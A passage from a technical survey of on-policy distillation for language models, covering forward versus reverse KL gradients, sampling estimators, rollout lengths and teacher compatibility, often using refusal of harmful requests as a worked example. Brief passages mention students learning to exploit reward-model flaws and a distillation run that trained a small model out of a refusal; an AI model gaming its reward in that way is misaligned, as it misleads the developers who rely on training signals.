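- **Teacher-mixed sampling.** Small students found that the teacher gave high probability to degenerate text, such as repeated phrases. The algorithm instead samples each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. It then corrects for the mixture by weighting each token by the ratio of the student's probability to the mixture's. The exact correction would multiply these ratios over all tokens so far. Because that product is very noisy, the algorithm keeps only the current ratio.
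- **Length normalization.** The average score at any prefix is minus the reverse KL there, so it is never positive. Each further token lowers the expected total, and a student can limit its losses by stopping early. Some students learned to write nothing. The algorithm therefore divides the sum of later scores by the number of tokens it covers.
- **Clipping and ordinary training.** The algorithm limits the influence of extreme probability ratios and adds next-token training on general text, which helps to preserve earlier abilities.

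Song and Zheng report that without teacher-mixed sampling or length normalization, the reverse KL can keep decreasing while the student learns to write repetitive, very short or meaningless responses, so a falling loss does not rule out these problems. Agarwal and colleagues presented GKD as simpler and more stable because it does not backpropagate through sampling and needs none of these techniques.

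Gu and colleagues trained students of 120 million to 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 human-written examples of instruction following. GPT-4 graded the students' answers, and each score is the students' points as a percentage of those it gave to reference answers. A 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 60.7 with MiniLLM and 51.0 with SFT on the teacher's responses, while its teacher scored 70.3. The difference was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter student, which scored 76.4 with MiniLLM and 73.6 with SFT, while its teacher scored 79.0. MiniLLM beat the other methods in nearly every comparison, but it changes both the divergence and who writes the training text, so these results don't show which change helped.

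### How each divergence changes the student's probabilities

Training adjusts a student through its logits, the scores z_v that the model computes for each token v before converting them into probabilities. The conversion, called softmax, is

$$q(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial \ln q(u)}{\partial z_v}=\mathbb{1}[u=v]-q(v)$$

The indicator is 1 if u and v are the same token and 0 otherwise. Raising one logit thus raises the probability of its own token and lowers all the others. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, use this to derive the gradients of both divergences at a fixed prefix. In forward KL, only the term −Σ p(u) ln q(u) depends on the student, so

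$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{forward}}}{\partial z_v} = -\sum_u p(u)\big(\mathbb{1}[u=v]-q(v)\big) = q(v)-p(v)$$

For reverse KL, let r(u) = ln(q(u)/p(u)). The product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{reverse}}}{\partial z_v} = \sum_u q(u)\big(\mathbb{1}[u=v]-q(v)\big)\big(r(u)+1\big) = q(v)\big[r(v)-D_{\text{reverse}}\big]$$

The last step uses the fact that the average of r under the student's probabilities is the reverse KL itself.

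Gradient descent moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. The table applies the formulas to the three-option example, treating each option as a single token. A positive number means that gradient descent raises the logit.

| Student's fault | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rarely answers safely | 0.39 | 0.01 | +0.38 | +0.04 |
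| The same, but more rarely still | 0.39 | 0.0001 | +0.39 | +0.0009 |
| B complies too often | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.66 |
| The same, with a stricter teacher | 0.0001 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.52 |

The factor q(v) in the reverse KL gradient explains the first two rows. As the student's probability for a token falls towards zero, so does the push, even if the teacher gives that token a high probability. Reverse KL therefore does almost nothing directly to help a student recover a behaviour it has lost. In the last two rows, the log ratio dominates. For a token that the student often uses, reverse KL's downward push grows without limit as the teacher's probability falls towards zero. The push under forward KL is always between −1 and 1.

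A full-vocabulary loss partly answers the earlier concern that a teacher that scores only the student's tokens cannot reward a refusal the student never writes. The loss compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, including the first word of a refusal that the student did not write. With forward KL, it can raise that word's probability even if the student writes all the text. At the first token, the prefix is just the prompt, so the loss has the same effect there whoever writes the rest, apart from the effect of averaging over responses of different lengths. For refusals that depend on the opening word, the choice of divergence may therefore matter more than the source of the responses.

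The choice of divergence hardly matters when the student's probabilities are close to the teacher's. If q(v) differs from p(v) by a small amount d, both gradients are approximately d. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) concludes that a student learns in the same way under both divergences if it starts close to its teacher and can match it. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the conditions for both to reach the same optimum, including sufficient student capacity and exact optimization, rarely hold for language models. The choice should therefore matter most for a small student, or for one whose initial predictions differ greatly from its teacher's.

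### Forward KL leaves the student more random

Zucchet and Linderman also show how forward KL affects entropy, a measure H of how random a model's choices are. Suppose training has converged and someone multiplies the weights of the student's final layer by a number slightly above 1. Every logit grows by the same factor. At an optimum, a tiny change of this kind leaves the loss unchanged, so by the forward KL gradient the average of Σ (q(v) − p(v)) z_v over the training prefixes must be zero. At any one prefix, a logit differs from the log-probability only by a constant. The average of ln q(v) is therefore the same whether the weights are the student's probabilities or the teacher's, which gives, on average over the training prefixes,

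$$H(q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

If a student trained with forward KL does not fully match its teacher, it ends up more random than the teacher by exactly the remaining divergence. This also applies to SFT. Behaviours that are rare in the teacher may become more common in samples from such a student, although the equation does not determine which ones.

Reverse KL has no matching identity. In simulations with a small model, it lowered the student's entropy below the teacher's until the task became too hard for the student, and then raised it. Zucchet and Linderman saw no such rise on average in the language-model experiments. With JSD, entropy varied smoothly with β early in training but changed abruptly with β at convergence, so a small change in β can have a large effect on the finished student. Zucchet and Linderman attribute the low entropy of students after on-policy distillation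 to reverse KL at each token rather than to the student-written text.

### Sensitivity to the rollout source

The bounded push also makes forward KL less sensitive to who writes the text. At any prefix, the vector of forward KL gradients q − p has length at most √2. Let B be the largest factor by which the model can magnify this vector when it converts changes in logits into changes in weights. Piskorz and colleagues prove that if two rollout sources replace each other, the average forward KL update changes by at most

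$$2\sqrt{2}\,B \times \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of responses. If they differ by at most 5 percentage points on every such set, the update changes by at most 0.14 B.

Reverse KL has no such guarantee. At a prefix with two possible tokens, the student might give each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them δ and 1 − δ. Each logit's gradient then has size ¼ ln((1 − δ)/δ), which is 1.1 when δ is 1% and 3.5 when it is one in a million. If δ is small enough, a rollout source that visits this prefix slightly more often can therefore change the average update by any amount. Limiting how much the log ratios vary across tokens restores a guarantee.

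The forward KL bound is less useful for long responses, because two models seldom write the same long response and the distance between their text distributions can be close to 1. The bound then gives no information beyond the limited size of each update. It also covers only a single training step, so it cannot show that two finished students will behave alike. In experiments by Piskorz and colleagues (covered in a later section), forward KL was nevertheless less sensitive to the rollout source.

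### Why student text usually goes with reverse KL

The usual pairings follow from treating the whole response as the thing to match. The divergence between whole responses is a sum over positions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y)\,\|\,q(y)\big)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\big[\text{forward KL at } y_{<t}\big]$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(y)\,\|\,p(y)\big)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim q}\big[\text{reverse KL at } y_{<t}\big]$$

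KL over whole responses equals the expected sum of per-token KLs, with prefixes sampled from the teacher for forward KL and from the student for reverse KL. This equality holds for the value of the loss, but an algorithm that treats rollouts as fixed text does not follow the full gradient of reverse KL over responses. MiniLLM aims to follow that full gradient.

*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) notes that reverse KL also suits student-written text because it is an average over the student's own distribution. Each token the student writes is a sample from that distribution, so the teacher's score for that one token is enough to estimate reverse KL, as the next section explains. Likewise, a token the teacher writes gives an estimate of forward KL.

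Neither reason applies once a program has both models' full distributions at a prefix. It can then compute either sum over the vocabulary, wherever the prefix came from, at a greater cost in computation and memory. All four combinations become possible:

| | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher-written text** | Equals forward KL over responses; SFT estimates it from samples | Equals neither divergence over responses |
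| **Student-written text** | Equals neither divergence over responses | Equals reverse KL over responses, the objective of MiniLLM |

A combination can work well even if it matches neither divergence over responses. Agarwal and colleagues got good results on GSM8K with both of these combinations. Developers can also use several combinations at once. Song and Zheng describe DistiLLM-2, which applies forward KL to teacher-written responses and reverse KL to student-written ones.

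For refusal, the two less common combinations have different effects. Using teacher-written text with reverse KL trains a student that never refuses on complete refusals, but hardly raises the probability of their opening words. Student-written text with forward KL can include prefixes where the student has begun to comply. If the teacher would stop complying at that point, training can raise the probability of the words that begin a refusal.

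## The training loop: sampling, scoring and updating

A program for on-policy distillation is much like one for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines started from an existing reinforcement-learning program and replaced the reward with the teacher's scores.

### One training step

By default, each step uses 64 prompts and samples four rollouts for each, which makes 256 rollouts:

```
repeat for each training step:
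    prompts = 64 prompts, each used 4 times
    rollouts, old_logp = student.sample(prompts)
    teacher_logp = teacher.logprobs(prompts, rollouts)
    advantage = teacher_logp - old_logp      # one number per token
    new_logp = student.logprobs(prompts, rollouts)
    ratio = exp(new_logp - old_logp)
    loss = -mean(ratio * advantage)          # advantage held fixed
    change the student's weights to reduce the loss
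```

The student needs one forward pass (a run through the network) for every token it writes. The teacher receives the finished text and computes the probability it assigns to each token in a single forward pass, which limits the computation a large teacher requires.

The difference between the two log-probabilities is the sampled-token score. The program uses it as the advantage, the reinforcement-learning term for how strongly to encourage or discourage an action. Suppose the student wrote two tokens, having given each a probability of 0.40. If the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.05, its score is ln(0.05/0.40), or about −2.08. If the teacher gives the second a probability of 0.80, its score is ln(0.80/0.40), or about +0.69. Training makes the first token less likely after its prefix and the second more likely. The first token's update also raises the logits of all other tokens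 in proportion to the student's probabilities for them, regardless of the teacher's probabilities.

The ratio in the loss is an importance-sampling correction. If the program makes several updates on one batch, the student changes while the rollouts stay the same. A token that had a probability of 0.40 when the student wrote it may have 0.30 after a few updates, and the program then multiplies the token's advantage by 0.75. At the first update the ratio is 1, and the gradient is the advantage times the gradient of the token's log-probability.

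The student's weights stay fixed between updates, so it can generate all the rollouts for a step at once, and they are just as on-policy as rollouts generated one at a time. Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026) report in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* that generating 64 rollouts together took 1.9 seconds, compared with 80 seconds one at a time.

### A discount factor of zero

In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action usually includes rewards that come later. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much they count. If s is the sampled-token score, the advantage of token t is

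$$A_t = s_t + \gamma s_{t+1} + \gamma^2 s_{t+2} + \dots$$

Thinking Machines sets the discount factor γ to 0, so each token's update depends only on its own score. With γ = 1, the advantage also includes every later score in full, as in MiniLLM. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a positive γ is more mathematically correct but found that it did not improve results.

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. The token-level estimator (γ = 0) is biased, because on average it does not give the gradient of reverse KL over whole responses. The sequence-level estimator (γ = 1) is unbiased but has higher variance. Suppose every score has absolute value at most B, and the gradient of every token's log-probability has length at most G. For a response of T tokens, the token-level gradient is a sum of T terms of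 length at most BG, so its variance is at most T²B²G². In the sequence-level gradient, each of the T log-probability gradients is multiplied by a sum of up to T scores, which raises the bound to T⁴B²G². Doubling the response length multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 16.

These are worst cases, so Fu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a network moved a point along a line towards a target. In several runs, the gradient variance was at least ten times as high with γ at 0.75 or 1 as with smaller values. With γ = 1, the point often drifted off course.

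In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) tried a similar task in two dimensions, where the teacher and student initially headed for different targets. Both estimators worked when the two directions differed by 30 or 45 degrees. At 60 degrees and above, only the token-level estimator remained stable. They attribute this to the sequence-level estimator passing noisy teacher scores, from places the teacher seldom visits, back to earlier decisions. With an optimal teacher, the later scores were accurate and the sequence-level estimator worked too.

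With a zero discount, training may miss an early token whose consequences appear only later, such as the "Sure" that both models write but only the student follows with compliance. The student can still learn some habits that concern the whole response, such as brevity, because length depends on many separate choices between continuing and finishing, and the teacher can score each one where it occurs. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles*, reinforcement learning had trained the teacher to solve mathematics problems in shorter responses, and the student was the same model before that training. The student's responses fell from about 18,600 tokens to mostly between 5,500 and 6,700, although the student's training included no reward for brevity or correct answers. Its score on held-out problems rose from 0.846 to 0.895.

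### Stopping rollouts early

With a discount factor of zero, on-policy distillation can train on partial rollouts, because the score of token 50 is the same whether the student stops at token 51 or token 5,000. In reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer, the student has to finish its response before the program can judge it.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues tested shorter rollouts on competition mathematics, with students still writing full responses in the tests. One student averaged 54.8% after 29.7 hours of training with full rollouts, 55.0% after 10.2 hours with rollouts cut to a quarter of the maximum length, and 53.3% after 5.3 hours with a tenth. For a second pair of models, the student scored 74.1% with a tenth of the maximum length and 73.0% with full rollouts. In *Less is More* (2026), training on even fewer tokens, just the first 50 to 200, also beat full rollouts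 on a mathematics test.

But a fixed cut-off changes the objective, because tokens beyond it never contribute to the loss. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the stopping point at random and give later tokens more weight. Suppose the maximum is 1,000 tokens, divided into ten blocks of 100. Before each rollout, the program picks a block at random, and the student writes to the end of that block unless it finishes sooner. Only a tenth of the rollouts that would otherwise reach the last block do so, so the program multiplies the loss on tokens there by ten. On average, the summed gradient is then the same as with full rollouts. The method generated 25–48% fewer tokens and trained 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast, with similar accuracy.

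The rollout length needed to train a disposition depends on where the disposition appears in a response. A refusal usually comes within the first few dozen tokens, so a short rollout can include it. If a student tends to add a false claim of certainty at the end of a response, the teacher cannot penalise the claim when a fixed cut-off ends the rollout before it.

Accidental interruptions can also distort training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) warns against restarting interrupted responses from the beginning. Short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting makes them overrepresented and trains the student to write shorter responses. DeepSeek instead saves each token as the student writes it and resumes from the last saved token.

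### One token, the top k, or the whole vocabulary

The sampled-token score is one way to estimate the reverse KL gradient at a prefix. Other methods compare the student and teacher on a short list of k likely tokens, or on every token in the vocabulary.

| Signal | Log-probabilities per model for 1,000 tokens | Bias at a given prefix | Variance from the choice of token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 1,000 | None | High |
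| Top k, with k = 16 | 16,000 | Leaves out tokens beyond the list | None |
| Full vocabulary | About 150 million | None | None |

The last figure comes from Patiño and colleagues, for a Qwen model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. At four bytes per number, it amounts to 600 megabytes for one response and about 150 gigabytes for 256 responses. The burden is mainly storage and data transfer, because a model already has to calculate the logits of every token in the vocabulary to compute the probability of one.

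The sampled-token score can vary widely from one sample to the next. Suppose only two tokens are possible at a prefix. The student gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, and the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. If the student samples the first token, the update pushes that token's logit by −1.25. If it samples the second, the update pushes the first token's logit by −0.18. The average push is 0.40 × (−1.25) + 0.60 × (−0.18), or about −0.61, which is the value the full-vocabulary loss gives every time. The sampled estimate is therefore unbiased, but its standard deviation of 0.52 is almost as large as the magnitude of its average.

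Top-k losses avoid this noise. They usually take a list of k tokens, rescale each model's probabilities for those tokens to add up to 1, and compute the divergence between the rescaled distributions. According to Patiño and colleagues, the list normally contains the teacher's most likely tokens for forward KL and the student's for reverse KL.

Leaving tokens out of the list can hide a serious fault. Student B from the previous section refuses with probability 0.45, answers safely with 0.30 and complies harmfully with 0.25, while its teacher's probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. If the list contains only the first two options, the rescaled probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40 for the student and 0.61 and 0.39 for the teacher. The reverse KL between them is below 0.0001, compared with 0.60 for the full distributions, so training would hardly change how often the student complies harmfully.

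Real lists are longer, for example 16 tokens. The student's 16 most probable tokens must include any token to which it gives a probability above 1/17, so the list will include mistakes the student makes often. The teacher's 16 most probable tokens may leave these mistakes out, because the teacher may almost never write a token that the student often writes.

### Making the score more reliable

Fu and colleagues found three problems with the sampled-token score when they distilled a mathematics model into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

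- **Imbalance.** Most tokens received negative scores, so the few positive ones had a large influence. These were often filler words.
- **Unreliable guidance.** When the student fell into repetition, the teacher still gave the repeated tokens high probability.
- **Different tokens for the same text.** The teacher might write the marker that opens its reasoning in different pieces from the student, and so penalise a correct marker.

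Their fix compares the models on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. It also uses top-p sampling, in which the student draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, here 0.9. This keeps the student from generating very unlikely prefixes. Another option is to mask the problematic markers so that they don't count in the loss.

On five mathematics tests, the student averaged 28.2% before training and the teacher 56.0%. Training with sampled-token scores raised the student's average to 36.4%, and the new method without masking raised it to 41.7%. Masking the markers while still using sampled-token scores gave 40.7%, so masking alone achieved most of the same improvement. The new method had a larger advantage over masking alone when training alternated between mathematics and a household task in a text-based game. In that setting, it raised the mathematics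 average from 34.8% to 41.7%, while masking alone reached 36.6%.

The parts of the method also depended on one another. On one mathematics test, the sampled-token score gave 20.4%, the teacher's top tokens alone gave 17.7%, and combining them with top-p sampling gave 23.6%. Training collapsed without rescaling.

In *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026) remove the bias of a top-k loss by also using the token that the student wrote. The program computes the contribution of the tokens in the top-k list exactly, without rescaling. If the student's token is outside the list, the program adds that token's sampled-token score. In the student B example, a quarter of the rollouts would contain harmful compliance, and each of those would score ln(0.01/0.25), or −3.22.

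In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher that averaged 47.7% on seven mathematics tests. The student reached 40.7% with either the sampled-token score or an ordinary top-16 loss, and 45.1% with the corrected loss. The correction added 11 minutes to a training run of about four and a half hours. The experiment did not test the full vocabulary because that would have required too many computing resources.

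Fu and colleagues had tried similar corrections, but in their mixed training the two corrected versions averaged 36.2% and 33.7% in mathematics, below the 41.7% of their own biased method. One possible reason is that they used top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, while the correction relies on the student occasionally writing unlikely ones. Meng and colleagues sampled from the student's full distribution.

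DeepSeek uses the full distribution over the vocabulary instead of estimating from sampled tokens. It reports that sampled-token estimates give high-variance gradients and often make training unstable, while the full distribution gives steadier gradients and transfers the teacher's knowledge more faithfully. Storing the full distributions was difficult because DeepSeek had more than ten teachers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

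The training program stores the teacher's last hidden state at each position instead of the logits. This hidden state is the list of numbers from which the network's final layer computes the logits, so the program can recompute them when it needs them. In the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, the list has 7,168 entries, about one-eighteenth of the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The program also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that only one teacher's final layer has to be in a processor's memory at a time.

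### Behaviour the student almost never shows

Less noise does not help if the student never writes text the teacher would reward. Suppose a developer wants a student to admit when it does not know an answer, and the student begins such an admission once in 10,000 rollouts. If that rate stayed constant, 150 steps of 256 rollouts (38,400 rollouts) would contain about four admissions, with a 2% chance of none. Each admission might get a very high score, but the student would learn nothing from the other rollouts about how to complete one.

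A full-vocabulary reverse KL loss does not solve this, because its gradient is nearly zero for a token that the student almost never writes. Top-p sampling makes the problem worse because it would normally exclude such a token altogether. More rollouts would increase the number of admissions only in proportion. Thinking Machines used about 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each in its main mathematics experiment, which would have contained about 31 admissions.

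Developers therefore usually begin with SFT on the teacher's text. A thousand admissions written by the teacher give the student a thousand complete examples to learn from. Thinking Machines says that SFT makes new tokens possible for the student, and that training with reverse KL then selects among the behaviours it can already produce. In the mathematics experiment, SFT on 400,000 prompts brought the student to 60% on a competition test, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70%.

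A student may pick up its teacher's refusals or style during SFT, the first stage, which makes it harder to tell whether a disposition came from SFT or from on-policy distillation. A fair comparison of the two methods has to start both from the same student and measure what each adds.

Some students can skip the first stage. Thinking Machines made a teacher by applying reinforcement learning to the student's own base model, and with on-policy distillation alone the student matched the teacher's mathematics score in under ten steps. In an example from Patiño and colleagues, a small Gemma 4 model refused to explain how to make a fire, while a larger one explained the risks and then gave instructions. After 150 steps of distillation on wilderness-survival questions, the small model gave instructions too. They show its answers to only one question, so it is unclear how often it refused before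 or after training.

### Access to the teacher

The sampled-token score requires a teacher that returns log-probabilities for text it didn't generate. The teacher's weights can remain on another company's server. A top-k loss also needs the log-probabilities of the other tokens in the top k, and DeepSeek's full-vocabulary method needs the teacher's hidden states and final layer. Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model can meet these requirements.

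*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest teachers for web tasks usually provide neither full next-token probabilities nor a shared tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A developer training a student from such a black-box teacher receives only text, so the standard approach is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's responses, which *SODA* (2026) describes as simple and stable. But those responses combine the teacher's decisions with its phrasing and tone, and SFT trains the student to imitate all three.

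An on-policy method for black-box teachers has to derive feedback on the student's own responses from the teacher's text. Generative adversarial distillation, which *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces, does this with a third model, the discriminator. For each prompt x, the discriminator D assigns one score to the teacher's response and another to the student's, and it trains to minimize

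$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}})-D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

where σ is a function that converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's response scores much higher. The student then trains by reinforcement learning to raise its own score, and the two models continue to train against each other.

Training with a discriminator still uses the student's own text but loses the teacher's score for each token. The discriminator scores a whole response, as a reward model does, and it can base that score on any difference between the teacher's and student's responses. If the teacher refuses more often, or just uses more headings, the student may raise its score by doing the same.

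## When the teacher's scores on student text mislead

On-policy distillation has the teacher score text that it would not have written. Reinforcement learning has a related weakness, because a student can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model without improving at the task. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" by comparison, arguing that a low reverse KL always means a high probability of desirable behaviour "from the teacher model's point of view".

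### What a low reverse KL guarantees

Part of this claim follows from Pinsker's inequality. If D is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over complete responses, the probabilities that the two models give to any set of responses differ by at most √(D/2). When D is 0.02, the student's attack success rate can exceed the teacher's on the same prompts by at most 10 percentage points.

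This bound uses the sum of the divergences at all tokens, which can be large even when the average per token is small. If a 1,000-token response has an average divergence of 0.001 per token, D is 1 and the bound rises to 71 percentage points. A single bad token also has little effect on the average. If the student is almost certain of a token that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million probability, that token adds 13.8 to the sum but only 0.0017 to the average over 8,000 tokens.

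The theorem also applies only once the student is close to its teacher, and it does not establish whether training on the teacher's scores will bring the student that close. Because the teacher is the standard, a student can meet it perfectly and still reproduce all the teacher's faults.

### The score depends on the reply so far

In the ice-cube example from the first section, the teacher could solve the problem itself, but it penalized only the start of the wrong line of thought and not the wrong final answer. This is because the teacher's probabilities describe how the student's text is likely to continue, and a wrong argument is likely to end in a wrong answer.

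The teacher's scores can also mislead when the student is learning a disposition, such as refusing harmful requests. Suppose the teacher starts to comply with 1% of harmful requests and the student with 30%. Once a reply has started to comply, the teacher continues complying 90% of the time and the student 80%. The student's compliant opening scores ln(0.01/0.30), or −3.40, so training discourages it. But continuing scores ln(0.90/0.80), or +0.12, so training makes the student slightly more likely to finish a harmful answer it has started. A score in the middle of a reply therefore reflects consistency with the reply so far as well as what the teacher would choose from the start.

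These numbers are invented. A teacher that reliably breaks off harmful answers would also give large negative scores in the middle. The experiments in this section mostly use mathematics, code and exam questions, so applying their results to refusal is an inference. A later section covers how safety scores fade towards the end of a reply.

### How often the scores favour right answers

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, checked the scores that teachers gave to final answers. The student was Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode (long reasoning before the answer) switched off. For each of 500 mathematics questions, they took one correct and one incorrect response from the student. They called a score noisy if it was negative on a correct answer or positive on an incorrect one.

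With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 20.4% of the correct answers had negative scores and 40.8% of the incorrect ones had positive scores, so 30.6% of scores were noisy overall. That rate rose to 34.7% with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter one. The largest teacher gave negative scores to 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the incorrect ones, so the sign of the score barely distinguished them. Ding and Zhang attribute the increase in noise to the growing difference between how the teacher and student write.

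Some of the scores described as noisy are reasonable. If a wrong answer follows from the student's earlier working, as in the ice-cube example, the teacher should give it a high probability, and the useful penalty belongs on the earlier step that led to it. Judging scores by their sign alone also ignores their size. If the student gives a correct answer a probability of 0.999 and the teacher gives it 0.998, the score is negative but has almost no effect.

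*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* examines the steps before the answer as well. At a given prefix, let s(v) be the student's chance of eventually answering correctly after writing token v. The fastest way to raise the overall chance of success is to change each logit in proportion to

$$q(v)\,\big[s(v)-\bar s\,\big]$$

where s̄ is the average of s under the student's probabilities. Reverse KL changes the logits by an expression of the same form, with the log ratio ln(p(v)/q(v)) in place of s(v). The paper compares the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that the teacher's signal points exactly towards success, and −1 means that it points exactly away.

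Estimating s(v) takes many samples. The researchers generated 200 responses to each question, then 45,000 to 200,000 continuations from selected points. They tested students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters with eight teachers each. Three were larger models, and five were copies of the student with worked solutions in the prompt.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the average cosine was only 0.027 for the smaller student and 0.026 for the larger, with a standard deviation above 0.8. With only two tokens to compare, the cosine must be 1 or −1. If it were 1 or −1 at every point, an average of 0.027 would mean the teacher's signal pointed the right way at about 51% of the points.

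The teacher's signal was better on the student's incorrect responses. For the larger student on BoolQ, the average cosine was 0.058 on incorrect responses and 0.001 on correct ones. The same pattern appeared for the smaller student and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. For the larger student on MMLU, however, the difference was significant only after the researchers gave more weight to choices that strongly affected success. They did not train any students, so the results describe the direction of a single update, not the outcome of a whole training run.

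### Similar gains without a teacher

Students improve even though many of the teacher's scores seem unreliable. Ding and Zhang trained one student only on responses with noisy final-answer scores, another only on the remaining responses, and a third on all of them. All three reached similar accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test.

They then looked for the tokens responsible for the gains. More than half of the scores were smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value, mostly on tokens the student was very confident about. Training only on the 20% of tokens the student had given the lowest probabilities worked about as well as training on all of them. When they removed the teacher and gave each of these tokens a fixed score of −0.5, accuracy still rose about as much. With a fixed score of +0.2, the responses shrank to almost nothing within 40 steps.

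A fixed penalty can help because it moves probability from unlikely tokens to more likely ones, which keeps the student from following improbable lines of reasoning. A version with larger penalties where the student was less certain raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.4% to 48.9%, while on-policy distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher reached 32.1%.

However, the untrained student already scored 46.6% with thinking mode on. Much of the gain may therefore come from recovering an ability it already had. This would also explain why responses grew to about 12,000 tokens under the fixed penalty.

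Better accuracy after on-policy distillation is thus weak evidence that the student learned anything from the teacher. A fixed penalty can also serve as a control in experiments on dispositions. It contains no information about which requests a particular teacher refuses, so if a student's refusals change just as much under the penalty as under distillation, the teacher's scores are not the cause.

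### Which teachers a student can learn from

Other experiments show that the choice of teacher has a large effect. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) held the student and training recipe fixed and changed the teacher. They concluded that success requires a teacher that reasons in a way compatible with the student's and knows something the student has not already learned from similar training.

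They measured compatibility with the overlap ratio. At each prefix of the student's text, they listed the 16 most probable tokens for each model and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. If 12 tokens appear on both, the ratio is 75%.

To test the first condition, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, which had only been pre-trained, once with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers. The teachers scored broadly alike in mathematics, but one was a base model that had gone straight to reinforcement learning, and the other was Qwen's standard chat version. The reinforcement-learning teacher had a higher initial overlap with the student and produced a better student. The overlap ratios later converged, but the difference in accuracy remained.

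The evidence for the second condition comes from models in one family. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B on responses from its R1 model. JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-7B scores slightly higher on tests than JustRL-1.5B, so by test scores alone it should be the better teacher.

| Student | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Closed more than 80% of the gap to the teacher |
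| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | No improvement |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Fell back to its level before reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Fell to about the same level |

The last two rows are the reverse-distillation experiments, and in the last one a slightly better teacher made its student worse. Li and colleagues conclude that the two R1-Distill models give nearly the same probabilities on the student's text despite differing in size. They also conclude that distillation replaces the student's way of reasoning with the teacher's, regardless of which works better. A fixed penalty on unlikely tokens could not explain why the same student improves with one teacher but not with another. If the finding extends beyond mathematics, on-policy distillation could also overwrite dispositions that a student acquired through reinforcement learning.

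In the successful run, the overlap ratio rose from about 72% to 91%, while in the failed run it hardly changed. The shared tokens accounted for 97–99% of each model's probability throughout. Training on the shared tokens alone worked nearly as well as training on the student's full top 16, while training on the other tokens was much less effective.

When one correct and one incorrect response were paired at random, the failed teacher, R1-Distill-7B, still gave the correct one the higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. So a teacher's scores can rank whole responses well and still give the student no useful direction at each token. Li and colleagues suggest that the updates from R1-Distill-7B's scores at different tokens partly cancelled out, but they did not test this directly.

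They propose two remedies for poor compatibility:

- **SFT first.** They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter base model on 200,000 responses from the chat version before distilling on about 30,000 further prompts. This student started with a much higher overlap and ended with higher accuracy than one that skipped SFT. It had also seen far more training text, which may account for part of its lead.
- **The teacher's own prompts.** Changing only the instructions around each problem to match those in the teacher's training improved accuracy on all three tests. Using the same problems as the teacher's training helped as well, but made the student's choices much less varied. Li and colleagues therefore recommend mixing in other problems.

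The second remedy also shows that a higher overlap ratio does not always mean higher accuracy. Training on the teacher's own problems gave higher accuracy but a lower ratio throughout training, because the student had concentrated its probability on fewer shared tokens.

### High agreement on repetitive text

Overlap can stay high even as a student's performance collapses. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, call this "spurious agreement". Their student, a Qwen base model, and its teacher, a Qwen chat model, end their responses with different special tokens.

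The teacher gave the student's end token a very low score, so training made that token less likely. The student rarely wrote the teacher's end token, so training could not make it more likely. With no way to stop, the student wrote longer and longer responses that eventually repeated themselves.

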